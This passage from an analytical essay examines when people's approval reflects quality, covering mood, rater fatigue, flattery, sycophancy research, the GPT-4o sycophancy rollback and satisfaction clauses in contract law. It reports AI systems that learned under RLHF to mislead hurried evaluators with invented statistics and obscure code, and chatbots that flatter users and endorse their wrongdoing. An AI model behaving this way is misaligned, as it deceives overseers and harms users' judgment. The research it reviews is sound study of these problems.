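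Other experiments found that labels had less effect. Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, with a human label, an AI label or no author line. The labels didn't shift average ratings, though people thought the stories labelled as human had taken far longer to write, typically about two and a half hours. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), readers preferred relationship advice written by AI to advice written by people, whichever label it carried. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since someone judging literary style may be thinking about the writer's skill, while someone reading advice probably cares mostly about whether it would help.

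Readers may guess who wrote a text even when it carries no label. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), participants rated ten poems without knowing who wrote them, and they rated the AI-written ones higher, at 5.30 against 4.18 on a seven-point scale. Yet they judged their own top-rated poems to be human 73% of the time, and their other poems 52% of the time. The same poem was rated 0.89 points higher by participants who thought a person wrote it. They rated the poems before judging the source, so liking a poem may have led them to credit a human. But some may have formed a guess while reading, and their enjoyment may have depended on it. That possibility makes the disclosure test hard to apply even when nobody has lied. If a reader assumed a human author, telling her that a machine wrote the poem corrects a belief that may have helped produce her reaction.

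Whether a text's origin distorts a reader's judgment depends on how she uses it. She may treat it as evidence about the text, as when a famous name leads her to expect good prose. Once she has read the story, she has better evidence than the name, and if the name still affects her score, it is distorting her judgment. Or she may value the origin for its own sake, as many readers of war memoirs do, and she can't tell from the sentences alone whether the writer was there. Readers could treat a writer's effort in either way. Todasco found that people who imagined more effort behind a story enjoyed it more, including when it was labeled as written by an AI, but enjoying a story may also lead people to imagine more effort.

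A story's origin may matter to readers only as evidence of its quality, or they may value human authorship for itself. The system's lie about the novelist is wrong on either view, because it gives readers false evidence or fakes something they value. The two views differ on whether readers should be told truthfully who wrote each story. Hiding this gives a developer the fairest ratings if origin matters only as evidence, but if readers value human authorship for itself, they will rate the machine's stories higher than they would if they knew a machine wrote them.

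### When approval is only evidence

Deceiving the judge can't improve an answer to a factual question. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far approval can differ from correctness on two tasks with answer keys. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, while reading the whole passage at an ordinary pace would take about 15 minutes. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

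The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of the same task and one on general chatbot votes. For programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests.

| Training | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
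|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained reading model still invented evidence, but more convincingly, and one evaluator cited made-up statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator thought to write. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the answer key instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

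Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reward models for the reading task weren't given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. Training also truncated the passages given to the answering model, and by an automated count, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check long texts either. Chandna and colleagues respond that the original paper never mentions this choice.

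They then reran the setting with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after the original training. When they kept the newer model but restored the cuts to the passage, accuracy stayed near chance, though the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. Looking for that combination is a narrow standard, since a model could become more persuasive without becoming less accurate, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

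Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems. So the evidence that fluent wrong answers fool hurried, paid evaluators still stands, but it is uncertain how often ordinary training produces such answers. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behavior in released products. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), a paper on models that process images, still cites the 2024 experiment as showing that RLHF can make outputs more convincing without making them more accurate.

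The disclosure test can't replace the answer key here, because someone has to know the statistics were invented before anyone can disclose it. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few outputs themselves may be convinced by the same wrong answers.

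## Approval affected by mood or intoxication

A reader in a good mood may overrate a story even if no one has misled her about it. Psychologists distinguish integral feelings, which come from the thing being judged, such as fear produced by a thriller, from incidental feelings, which come from elsewhere, such as fear caused by a noise downstairs. Either kind can make the reader's heart race, and she can't always tell which one she is feeling.

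### Mistaking a mood for a verdict

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published their classic experiments on incidental feelings in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). They proposed that people often judge a thing by asking themselves, usually without noticing, how they feel about it. Someone who is gloomy for an unrelated reason may then mistake the gloom for a reaction to the thing, an error psychologists call misattribution.

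People easily mistake a mood for a reaction to the thing they are judging, because the causes of moods are usually in the background. Anger comes with an explanation because people are angry about something, but a bad mood need not be about anything. Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, add that when people consider something, they treat whatever comes to mind as relevant to it unless something makes them doubt that. If so, pointing out the real source of a mood should stop people from counting it in their judgment.

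In the first experiment, Schwarz and Clore had 61 students sit in a small, dark, soundproof room. They told some students that the room tended to make people tense and depressed, told others that it tended to make people elated, and told the rest nothing. Each student then described a happy or sad event from their own life in detail and rated their satisfaction with life as a whole. Describing a sad event lowered students' satisfaction, but not if they had been told the room was depressing and could blame it for their mood. It lowered satisfaction most among students told the room was elating. All these students had just recalled sad events, so the memories alone can't explain the differences.

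In the second experiment, an interviewer phoned students at the University of Illinois on either the first sunny days of spring or rainy days soon afterwards, pretending to call from out of town. On a ten-point scale, students rated their life satisfaction at 6.57 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones. When the interviewer first asked about the weather, students called on rainy days did not give lower ratings.

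The interviewer's question was in effect a disclosure test, and the low ratings failed it. But in both experiments, pointing out the source of a mood made a difference only when the mood was bad. Schwarz and Clore had expected this because they thought people look for explanations of bad moods more than of good ones. This suggests that disclosure may not protect readers from a system that cheers them up.

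### Larger tests of the weather effect

The weather experiment had 84 participants in six groups, so the comparison between 6.57 and 4.86 is based on roughly 28 students. The 1.71-point difference is also suspiciously large. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that the gap in life satisfaction between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse is only about 1.5 points on the same scale.

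Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2012), in *Subjective Well-Being*, matched an Australian household survey to weather records from the time of each interview. Because the survey interviews the same people repeatedly, they could compare each person's answers on bright and dull days. One standard deviation more sunshine than average raised satisfaction by 0.012 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Satisfaction differed by only 0.32 points between the best and worst weather in the data, less than a fifth of the 1983 gap.

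Feddersen and colleagues still conclude that weather matters, and compare its effect to that of acquiring a mild disability, which they estimate at only about 0.06 points. Simonsohn, looking at the same 90,000 or so observations, calls the weather effect basically zero. Both descriptions are defensible, since a very large sample can make a tiny effect statistically significant.

Simonsohn considers whether differences in design could explain the failure to replicate. One suggestion is that the first sunny day after a long winter affects people more than an ordinary sunny day, but most of the effect in the 1983 data came from the rainy days, which were several days into a rainy spell. A study of a million Americans also found no larger effect from unseasonable weather. More recently, Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*, reported on a study of nearly 30,000 people in China, who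 were slightly more satisfied with their lives on sunnier days.

Simonsohn agrees that the misattribution theory could be right even if the weather finding isn't. As Schwarz told him, the 1983 study was about mistaking the source of a mood, and the large surveys didn't measure mood. The average effect of weather on mood may also hide differences between people. *Come rain or come shine* tracked the daily moods of 497 adolescents for 30 days and found some whose mood improved with warm, sunny weather, some whose mood got worse, and some whom the weather barely affected.

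Feddersen and colleagues also found that weather had almost no effect on people's answers to nine narrower questions, such as those about their health, job or neighbourhood. Its effect on the general question shrank as people gained experience with the survey. They take this to mean that mood affects answers when a question is hard. If so, mood may affect answers to "How good is this story?" more than answers to "Did the ending make sense?", because the first is probably closer to the general question.

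### Cookies in the classroom

A randomized trial gives better evidence that something pleasant but irrelevant can raise a rating. Hessler, Pöpping and colleagues (2018), in *Availability of cookies during an academic course session affects evaluation of teaching*, split 118 medical students into 20 groups for a session on emergency medicine. Ten groups had free access to 500 grams of chocolate cookies and the other ten had none. The teachers and material were the same for everyone.

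| Evaluation, from the 112 students who returned the form | Cookies | No cookies | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 113.4 | 109.2 | 0.68 |
| Course material | 10.1 | 8.4 | 0.66 |
| Course overall | 224.5 | 217.2 | 0.51 |

The overall score rose by only about 3%, but scores varied little between students, so the rise was half a standard deviation. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random student with cookies would rate the course above a random student without them about 64% of the time. The Daily Princetonian's *The sweeter side of academics* (2007) describes an earlier study in which chocolate had the same kind of effect on course evaluations.

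The trial doesn't show that mood was responsible. The students may have felt grateful to the teachers, or concentrated better because they weren't hungry. The cookies also went to whole groups, and sharing food may make a group's session livelier, so the ratings within a group aren't independent. Still, the score for the course material is hard to defend as a reaction to the material, because every group had the same material.

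It is less clear whether the cookies distorted the overall score. They are relevant if the score is meant to show whether students had a good afternoon. Someone deciding whether to keep the course on the curriculum would want a score that leaves them out, or at least should know that the department could serve the same cookies at a different course.

### States that things are made for

A judge's state can affect a reaction without misattribution. Hunger is unpleasant, so diners who enjoy their soup more when hungry aren't mistaking hunger for the taste of soup. The soup itself gives them more pleasure, which makes the pleasure integral even though its strength depends on their hunger. Dinner is also meant for hungry people, so a chef would learn little about a menu by testing it on people who had just finished lunch. The chef would also learn little from somebody who hadn't eaten for two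 days, because she would enjoy almost anything.

This suggests two conditions for treating a state as normal. People should ordinarily be in that state when they use the thing, and it should leave them able to tell better examples from worse ones. The second condition excludes states like the one produced by the imaginary drug that made people love everything.

Club comedians write for people who have had a drink or two, and they drop the jokes that fail with that audience. The audience still laughs at some jokes more than others, so a couple of drinks meets both conditions. After eight drinks, the same people may laugh just as hard at a waiter dropping a tray. Even two drinks would be a perturbing factor for someone judging a subtle satirical novel.

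Suppose a comedian pipes laughing gas into the theatre and the audience roars with laughter. Some people may be laughing without finding anything funny, so they don't have the reaction in the schema, amusement. Others may be amused by the act, but also by the fire-safety announcement. Their amusement fails the second condition, so it isn't evidence that the act is funny.

Suppose the comedian spends a year learning which jokes work on audiences who have breathed laughing gas. He finds that slow, silly, repetitive jokes do best, and his audiences come to prefer his act to those of rivals who also use the gas. He has got better at something, and it seems fair to call his act funny for people on laughing gas. Calling it simply funny would be misleading, because people who hear that a show is funny don't expect to need laughing gas to enjoy it.

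The main difference between the gas and the wine is therefore custom, since people ordinarily drink at comedy clubs but don't inhale nitrous oxide there. A rich enough theatre chain could change that custom, so this distinction has the same weakness as the statistical definition of normal conditions. The second condition only partly solves this problem, because the comedian's regulars can tell good gas comedy from bad.

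Whether a feeling is incidental depends on what someone is judging. If a director plays ominous music over a shot of an empty corridor, viewers get nervous. Their fear is integral when they judge the film, because the music is part of it. But if a producer uses the scene to judge the script, the same fear is partly incidental, because some of it came from the music.

**Grief and a sad song.** A woman whose father has just died cries at a song about a dead father. She was grieving before the song began, so she may think it more moving than it is. Schwarz and Clore discuss the opposite case, from experiments by the psychologist Leonard Martin and his colleagues. People who felt happy while judging whether a sad story had made them sad tended to conclude that it hadn't. Martin argued that a good mood can therefore be a sign that something is bad. Schwarz and Clore reply that the mood was, as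 always, a sign that the story was pleasant, which is a fault in a story meant to sadden.

On either interpretation, a cheerful person is a poor judge of a sad song. A mourner may be a better one, if she can still tell songs apart. If she also cries at a supermarket jingle, her reaction comes from her grief rather than from the song. But if the sad song moves her while a sentimental one irritates her, grief has probably made her notice things that other listeners miss. People also choose songs for funerals, where they don't expect listeners to be calm and contented.

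So being sober, rested and calm is a good default but not the normal condition for every quality.

### Tired and moody raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that people who compare chatbot answers for a living may prefer different answers when under sustained stress. So far this is an untested hypothesis, though they have a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain concerns workers who label harmful content, and preference data rarely include records of workload or breaks. The best available evidence comes from people labelling text for other purposes.

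Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students, all native speakers of Setswana, label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative or neutral, with two extra categories for unclear cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests that they were labeling automatically. The students had sped up most before agreement dropped, so working faster didn't explain the fall.

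Timing was the best predictor of agreement. When all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, agreement was 0.98, and when their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the later, more scattered batches to coursework deadlines. Students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may also have been sitting together, in which case 0.98 may reflect discussion more than careful labelling. The study had three students and no control over their schedules, so it can't separate fatigue from these explanations.

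*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, checked whether its annotators' judgments drifted. One annotator called passages annoying at a steady rate after the first fifth of the work. The other's rate for recent papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on different days, but stayed flat within each batch. Tiredness would more likely cause a gradual change, so the cause seems to be something that differed between the days. It may not have been mood, because the researchers had analysed the first batch before the second began. When 80 items were shown again without notice, the two annotators repeated their earlier labels for 61 and 67 of them.

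Order effects are easier to demonstrate, because researchers can control the order. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came before one about offensive language, and 39.3% when it came after. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that judgments also change with the order of the items.

Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, built a system that picks annotators by past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and it reduced labelling errors in tests with simulated annotators. The simulation assumed that fatigue lowers performance by 2% or 4%, so the result is not evidence of how much fatigue affects real people.

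### Noise or bias

Whether these effects matter for training depends less on their size than on whether they consistently favour one kind of answer. If a good mood makes both answers in a pair seem equally better, its effect cancels out. Moods that favour one answer on some days and the other on different days also cancel out, given enough ratings.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show when the effect survives. The preference that the reward model learns is an average over the raters' states, weighted by how common each state is. Suppose that two answers are equally good and that rested raters choose each half the time. Tired raters lean towards the more confident-sounding answer, as if it had a one-point lead, so they choose it 73% of the time. If tired raters supply 30% of the ratings, the confident answer wins

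0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 73% ≈ 57%

of comparisons. The reward model will give it a lead of about 0.28 points, and collecting ten times as many ratings under the same conditions will only make that figure more precise.

Raters who work under the same conditions, such as long shifts, may also make correlated errors. If the errors of *n* raters have an average correlation of *r*, their ratings are equivalent to only about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With 1,000 ratings and a correlation of 0.05, that is about 20. Checking for agreement won't reveal the problem, because the raters may agree with one another throughout.

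To exploit a rater's mood or intoxication, a system must be able to detect or cause it. Sunshine is hard to exploit because its average effect is tiny and it affects every system's raters alike. Cookies are easier to exploit because a lecturer can bring them to her own course and not to her colleague's. Software can choose when to ask for a rating, and many phone apps already request a review just after the user has won a level. Thumbs-up ratings are especially exposed to this because each one scores a single answer, so the effect of mood can't cancel out as it can when a rater compares two answers.

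Small average effects are also less reassuring when a system deals with people one at a time. If sunshine improves some people's moods and worsens others', the average effect can be close to zero even though the effect on each person is not. A system that remembers its users could learn when each one is generous, much as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned which users would reward bad advice.

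Researchers can guard against part of this by randomizing the order of items. The study of annoying passages did so, which means a bad day would raise the annoyance rate for every type of paper by about the same amount and leave comparisons between them largely intact. Randomizing works for the effects of weather, deadlines and tiredness, which don't depend on the answer the rater is reading. It doesn't work if the answer itself puts her in a good mood, for instance by praising her, because that mood affects her rating of the answer wherever it falls in the order.

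## Approval won by flattery

A reader will find the effect of praise harder to discount than the effect of sunshine or free cookies, because the praise is part of the answer, alongside the facts and advice. Her pleasure is integral, meaning that the answer itself caused it. But she is pleased by a remark about herself, and she may attribute that pleasure to the quality of the answer.

Suppose Ann writes a story and asks two chatbots for comments. Both tell her that the dialogue works and the ending is rushed, and one adds that few amateurs write so well. She gives the plain answer a 6 and the flattering one an 8. The advice is the same, so the extra two points come from the compliment. The flattering answer is better only if enjoying praise is a good reason to like an answer.

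### Reasons of the wrong kind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* covers theories on which a thing is valuable if a favourable reaction to it is fitting. These theories seem well placed to exclude flattery, since their defenders can say that the compliment didn't merit the extra points. But defenders need a way to tell which reasons for a reaction bear on the thing's value.

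Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson raised this difficulty in 2000 with the example of a rich, generous and touchy friend who will stop sharing his wealth if he suspects you of envying it. That is a good reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions any less enviable. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, call this the problem of the wrong kind of reasons. They imagine an evil demon who will punish you severely unless you admire him. You then have an excellent reason to admire the demon, though he isn't at all admirable.

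It is hard to say what is wrong with this reason. One suggestion, based on a distinction by the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that the reason concerns the benefits of admiring the demon, not the demon itself. But the demon's readiness to punish people is a fact about the demon. Another suggestion is to count only the reasons people would have without threats or bribes, which is like adding an item to a list of normal conditions. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that some cases involve neither. Someone who thinks that only pleasure is valuable for its own sake may still have reason to love knowledge for its own sake, because people who chase only pleasure tend to get less of it. Parfit and Allan Gibbard would say that the threat is only a reason to *want* to admire the demon. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen don't see why useful effects should give people reasons for actions but not for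 attitudes.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen prefer the proposal that a reason of the right kind both justifies the reaction and is what the person reacts to. People admire a firefighter for her courage, and her courage justifies admiring her. The demon's threat may justify admiring him, but someone who managed to admire him wouldn't be admiring him *for* the threat. They concede that the proposal fails in some special cases, and they aren't sure that the problem has a solution.

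Flattery usually fails the two-role test. If someone asks Ann why she preferred the flattering answer, she will probably say that it understood her story, not that it complimented her. But she might admit that she liked the compliment. In that case she is reacting to the compliment, and it justifies calling the answer pleasant, just as kind words justify enjoying a birthday card. It doesn't justify calling the advice perceptive, because a compliment on her ear for prose has no bearing on whether her story's ending is rushed. Praise can therefore be the right kind of reason for one rating and the wrong kind for another, and a thumbs-up button doesn't distinguish between the two.

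D'Arms (2014), in *Velleman on Reacting and Valuing*, describes a similar mistake about humour. A man on a date is genuinely amused by a story an attractive woman tells him. When he retells it to a friend the next day, he realizes that neither the story nor her delivery was very funny. He had very good reasons to be amused, since being amused made the evening go well, but they weren't comic reasons. D'Arms concludes that a person can find something funny that isn't funny by the standards of his own sense of humour, which is more stable than his reactions on one night.

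Ann can test for flattery by showing both sets of comments to Ben, who has read her story and has no stake in her talent. If he finds the two sets equally useful, her extra two points probably came from being the person praised. The test isn't perfect, since Ben may be envious or may miss how much a kind word helps her, but it doesn't require Ann to work out which of her own feelings to trust.

The approval that flattery wins can't be dismissed just because flattery is dishonest. Dismissing it for that reason is an example of what D'Arms and Jacobson call the moralistic fallacy. A cruel joke can be funny even if it would be wrong to laugh. Similarly, a chatbot's answer to Ann could be good even if the chatbot shouldn't have flattered her. To show that the answer was bad, one has to show that the compliment was false or irrelevant to what she was rating.

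### Coaches and flatterers

People who ask for comments often want encouragement too. A running coach who lists every fault accurately but never says a kind word may soon lose all their runners. If praise keeps Ann writing, it gives her something she wants, and she could approve of it even if she knew exactly how it works. A defender of the flattering chatbot can therefore argue that it was a better coach.

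This defence works for sincere praise, which depends on the quality of the work. Suppose half of Ann's drafts are good. Her coach praises 80% of the good ones and 20% of the weak ones, so a draft he praises has an 80% chance of being good. A chatbot praises 95% of the good ones and 90% of the weak ones, so its praise raises the chance that a draft is good only from 50% to 51%. If Ann trusts the chatbot's compliments as much as the coach's, she will send a lot of weak drafts to publishers. The chatbot's praise also depends for its effect on people like the coach, since compliments would mean little if everybody gave them so freely.

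*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also locates the fault in praise that exceeds what the context warrants. It argues that earlier tests of sycophancy mostly missed this problem because they measured agreement instead. Deciding how much praise a draft warrants still requires judging the draft, which for a short story again raises the question of whose judgment to use.

Insincere praise can win approval even from people who know it is insincere. *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) reports a laboratory experiment in which 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The flattered group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their performance. They still felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than the neutral group did, and they responded much like the people who received sincere praise. The groups,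 of about 14 people each, were too small to show how strong the effect is, but the result suggests that the disclosure test won't reliably expose flattery.

Agreeing with a user's mistake is a different fault, and it is easy to condemn when the mistake is factual. Cases about a user's conduct are harder because no reference book can settle them. A chatbot can also please someone by disagreeing with her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, give the example of a user who says she thinks she did something wrong and is told that she did what was right for her. They call this social sycophancy because the model affirms the person and not just her statements.

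### What flattery does to users

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects on people in two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves as the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either supported the poster or agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to support the user or to find fault.

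| Effect of the supportive version, relative to the critical one | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |

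Participants also called the supportive chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one, so they didn't seem to think they were choosing comfort over honesty.

The critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. Part of each gap may therefore exist because that chatbot was too harsh. In the second experiment, nobody outside the conflict had judged who was at fault, so the results show that the chatbots made people's opinions diverge but not which opinions were mistaken. Since neither chatbot's verdict depended on what the user had done, approval of either one can't show that its advice was good.

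Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, with a further experiment that brought the total to 2,405 participants. They told some people that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, though an AI had written all of the replies. The label did not significantly change how flattery affected people's sense of being right or their willingness to make amends. Flattery had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective, which makes sense because praise is more convincing when it seems impartial.

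The paper also found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had ruled against the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The human rate for those posts is zero only because the researchers chose posts with that verdict. Any other judge, including another group of people, would side with some of the writers. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) adds that models and people often differ in their moral judgments, so a gap between them may not be sycophancy. Still, the posts had a clear consensus, so close cases can't fully explain a 51% rate.

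A later study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), included an ordinary chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues' design lacked. It compared four versions of one model. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be gently supportive and one to be strongly agreeable, while the ordinary version got no extra instructions. The study first tested how often each version kept to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly pushed back. The version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed contested policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions, and 198 others received comments on emails they had written.

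People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The agreeable versions didn't score significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. With about 50 people per version, each study could have missed small differences, but the results suggest that extra flattery wins little more approval once a model is as agreeable as the ordinary one.

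This study also gives defenders of flattery some support. An AI grader, using a six-level scale with half points, rated the final emails no better with the accurate version. The users who disliked that version may therefore have lost nothing by preferring another. But emails about headphones and noisy neighbours are a mild test, since a pleasant assistant can correct someone's grammar without challenging any belief she cares about.

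People may also have a good reason to prefer a sycophantic chatbot, and know what it is. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. Most people offered a choice of response styles chose the sycophantic one, because it made them feel understood and not because its advice was better. Feeling understood seems to be an honest reason of the right kind for calling a chatbot good company. But by the end of one three-week study, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. People who wanted to feel understood may not have wanted these results.

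If users can't easily notice flattery, a developer could point it out. People do recognize it when a researcher asks them about it. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than chatbots designed not to be. With a gap that large, a random rating of a sycophantic chatbot would exceed a random rating of the other kind about 95% of the time. But recognizing flattery may not be enough to resist it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but not its effect on them, measured partly by whether they thought they should apologize after a conflict. This fits Fogg and Nass's result.

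### Where models learn to flatter

The usual explanation is that raters reward flattery and training passes their preference on. Much of the early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023). The researchers scored pairs of chatbot answers on 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. The model was right on 71.3% of pairs it hadn't seen, about as often as a far larger reward model trained on the same data. With the other features held equal, people preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs.

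Later work suggests that this effect is smaller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured only small margins in favour of agreement, and found that the two answers in a pair were often equally agreeable, so the rater's choice gave no information about agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three families of open models through training. Models first learn to predict ordinary text, then to imitate example answers, and then to produce what raters prefer. Most of the sycophancy appeared before the last stage, which often added little or none on most tests. The four most sycophantic datasets all consisted of example answers.

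If this holds generally, then much of a model's flattery comes from answers that developers chose as examples, and better raters wouldn't remove it. But a result about three model families doesn't show that approval can never make a model more sycophantic, and in one case at OpenAI it apparently did.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, which produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A second OpenAI post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained how this happened.

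OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

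This can happen suddenly. Suppose a frank answer scores 7 on the main signal and 5 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 8. If users' ratings carry 30% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 6.4 to 5.9. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 6.5 to 6. The two answers tie at 40%, so a modest change in the weights can reverse which answer training encourages, even though no rater has changed her mind.

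Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its required pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

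OpenAI's A/B tests could hardly have revealed the problem, because they track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and flattery can raise all three. OpenAI had also just trained the model on thumbs ratings in this update, so good thumbs ratings were weak evidence that the model had improved. The testers were more like Hume's practised judges, who notice a fault before they can say what it is.

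As with Meta's leaderboard entry, anyone who thinks that actual users' reactions determine quality has trouble explaining what was wrong with the launch. They can point out that OpenAI published no figures from the tests and watched users' feedback after the launch before it acted, so perhaps the wider public liked the model less than the test users had. But OpenAI itself treats a thumbs-up only as evidence, since it says it is responsible for interpreting feedback correctly.

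OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and comment on them.

In the earlier post, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people get tired of. It may not help with the kind Ibrahim and colleagues studied, because a company that measured only how satisfied people were with the chatbot wouldn't see that they had become less satisfied with other people.

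## The reasonable person and the average consumer in law

OpenAI could decide for itself whether to trust its users or its expert testers. But when a buyer and a seller disagree about whether something is good enough, a court must decide whose reaction counts and give reasons that a higher court can review. Courts have chosen different people in cases about portraits, haystacks, magazines and eggs.

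### Contracts that promise satisfaction

In the 1870s a man named Gibson persuaded a man named Cranage to order an enlarged picture of his dead daughter, made from a small photograph. By Cranage's account, Gibson told him he needn't take the picture or pay for it unless it was perfectly satisfactory. Cranage disliked the result but couldn't clearly explain why. Gibson sent it back to the artist for changes, and Cranage refused to look at the new version until the trial, when he found the same faults in it.

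In *Gibson v. Cranage* (1878), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for Cranage. The court accepted that the picture might be excellent and that Cranage perhaps "ought to have been satisfied" with it, but held that the agreement gave him alone the right to decide. Gibson would therefore not have been entitled to payment even if all of Hume's critics had praised the picture.

Contracts for factory walls sometimes contain similar clauses, but courts usually treat those differently. The leading example is *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc* (1983), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court. General Motors was adding to a Chevrolet plant in Indiana, and its contractor, Baystone, hired Morin to put up aluminium walls. The contract gave the owner the final decision on matters of "artistic effect". The finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a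 sharp angle, so General Motors' representative rejected the walls, and Baystone refused to pay Morin the remaining $23,000. General Motors then accepted replacement walls that, according to some of the evidence, had the same stripes.

Morin won. The court followed section 228 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. When a contract requires the buyer's satisfaction, courts prefer to ask whether a reasonable person in the buyer's position would be satisfied, if that is practicable to determine. When the goods are a matter of personal taste, the test is whether the actual buyer is honestly satisfied.

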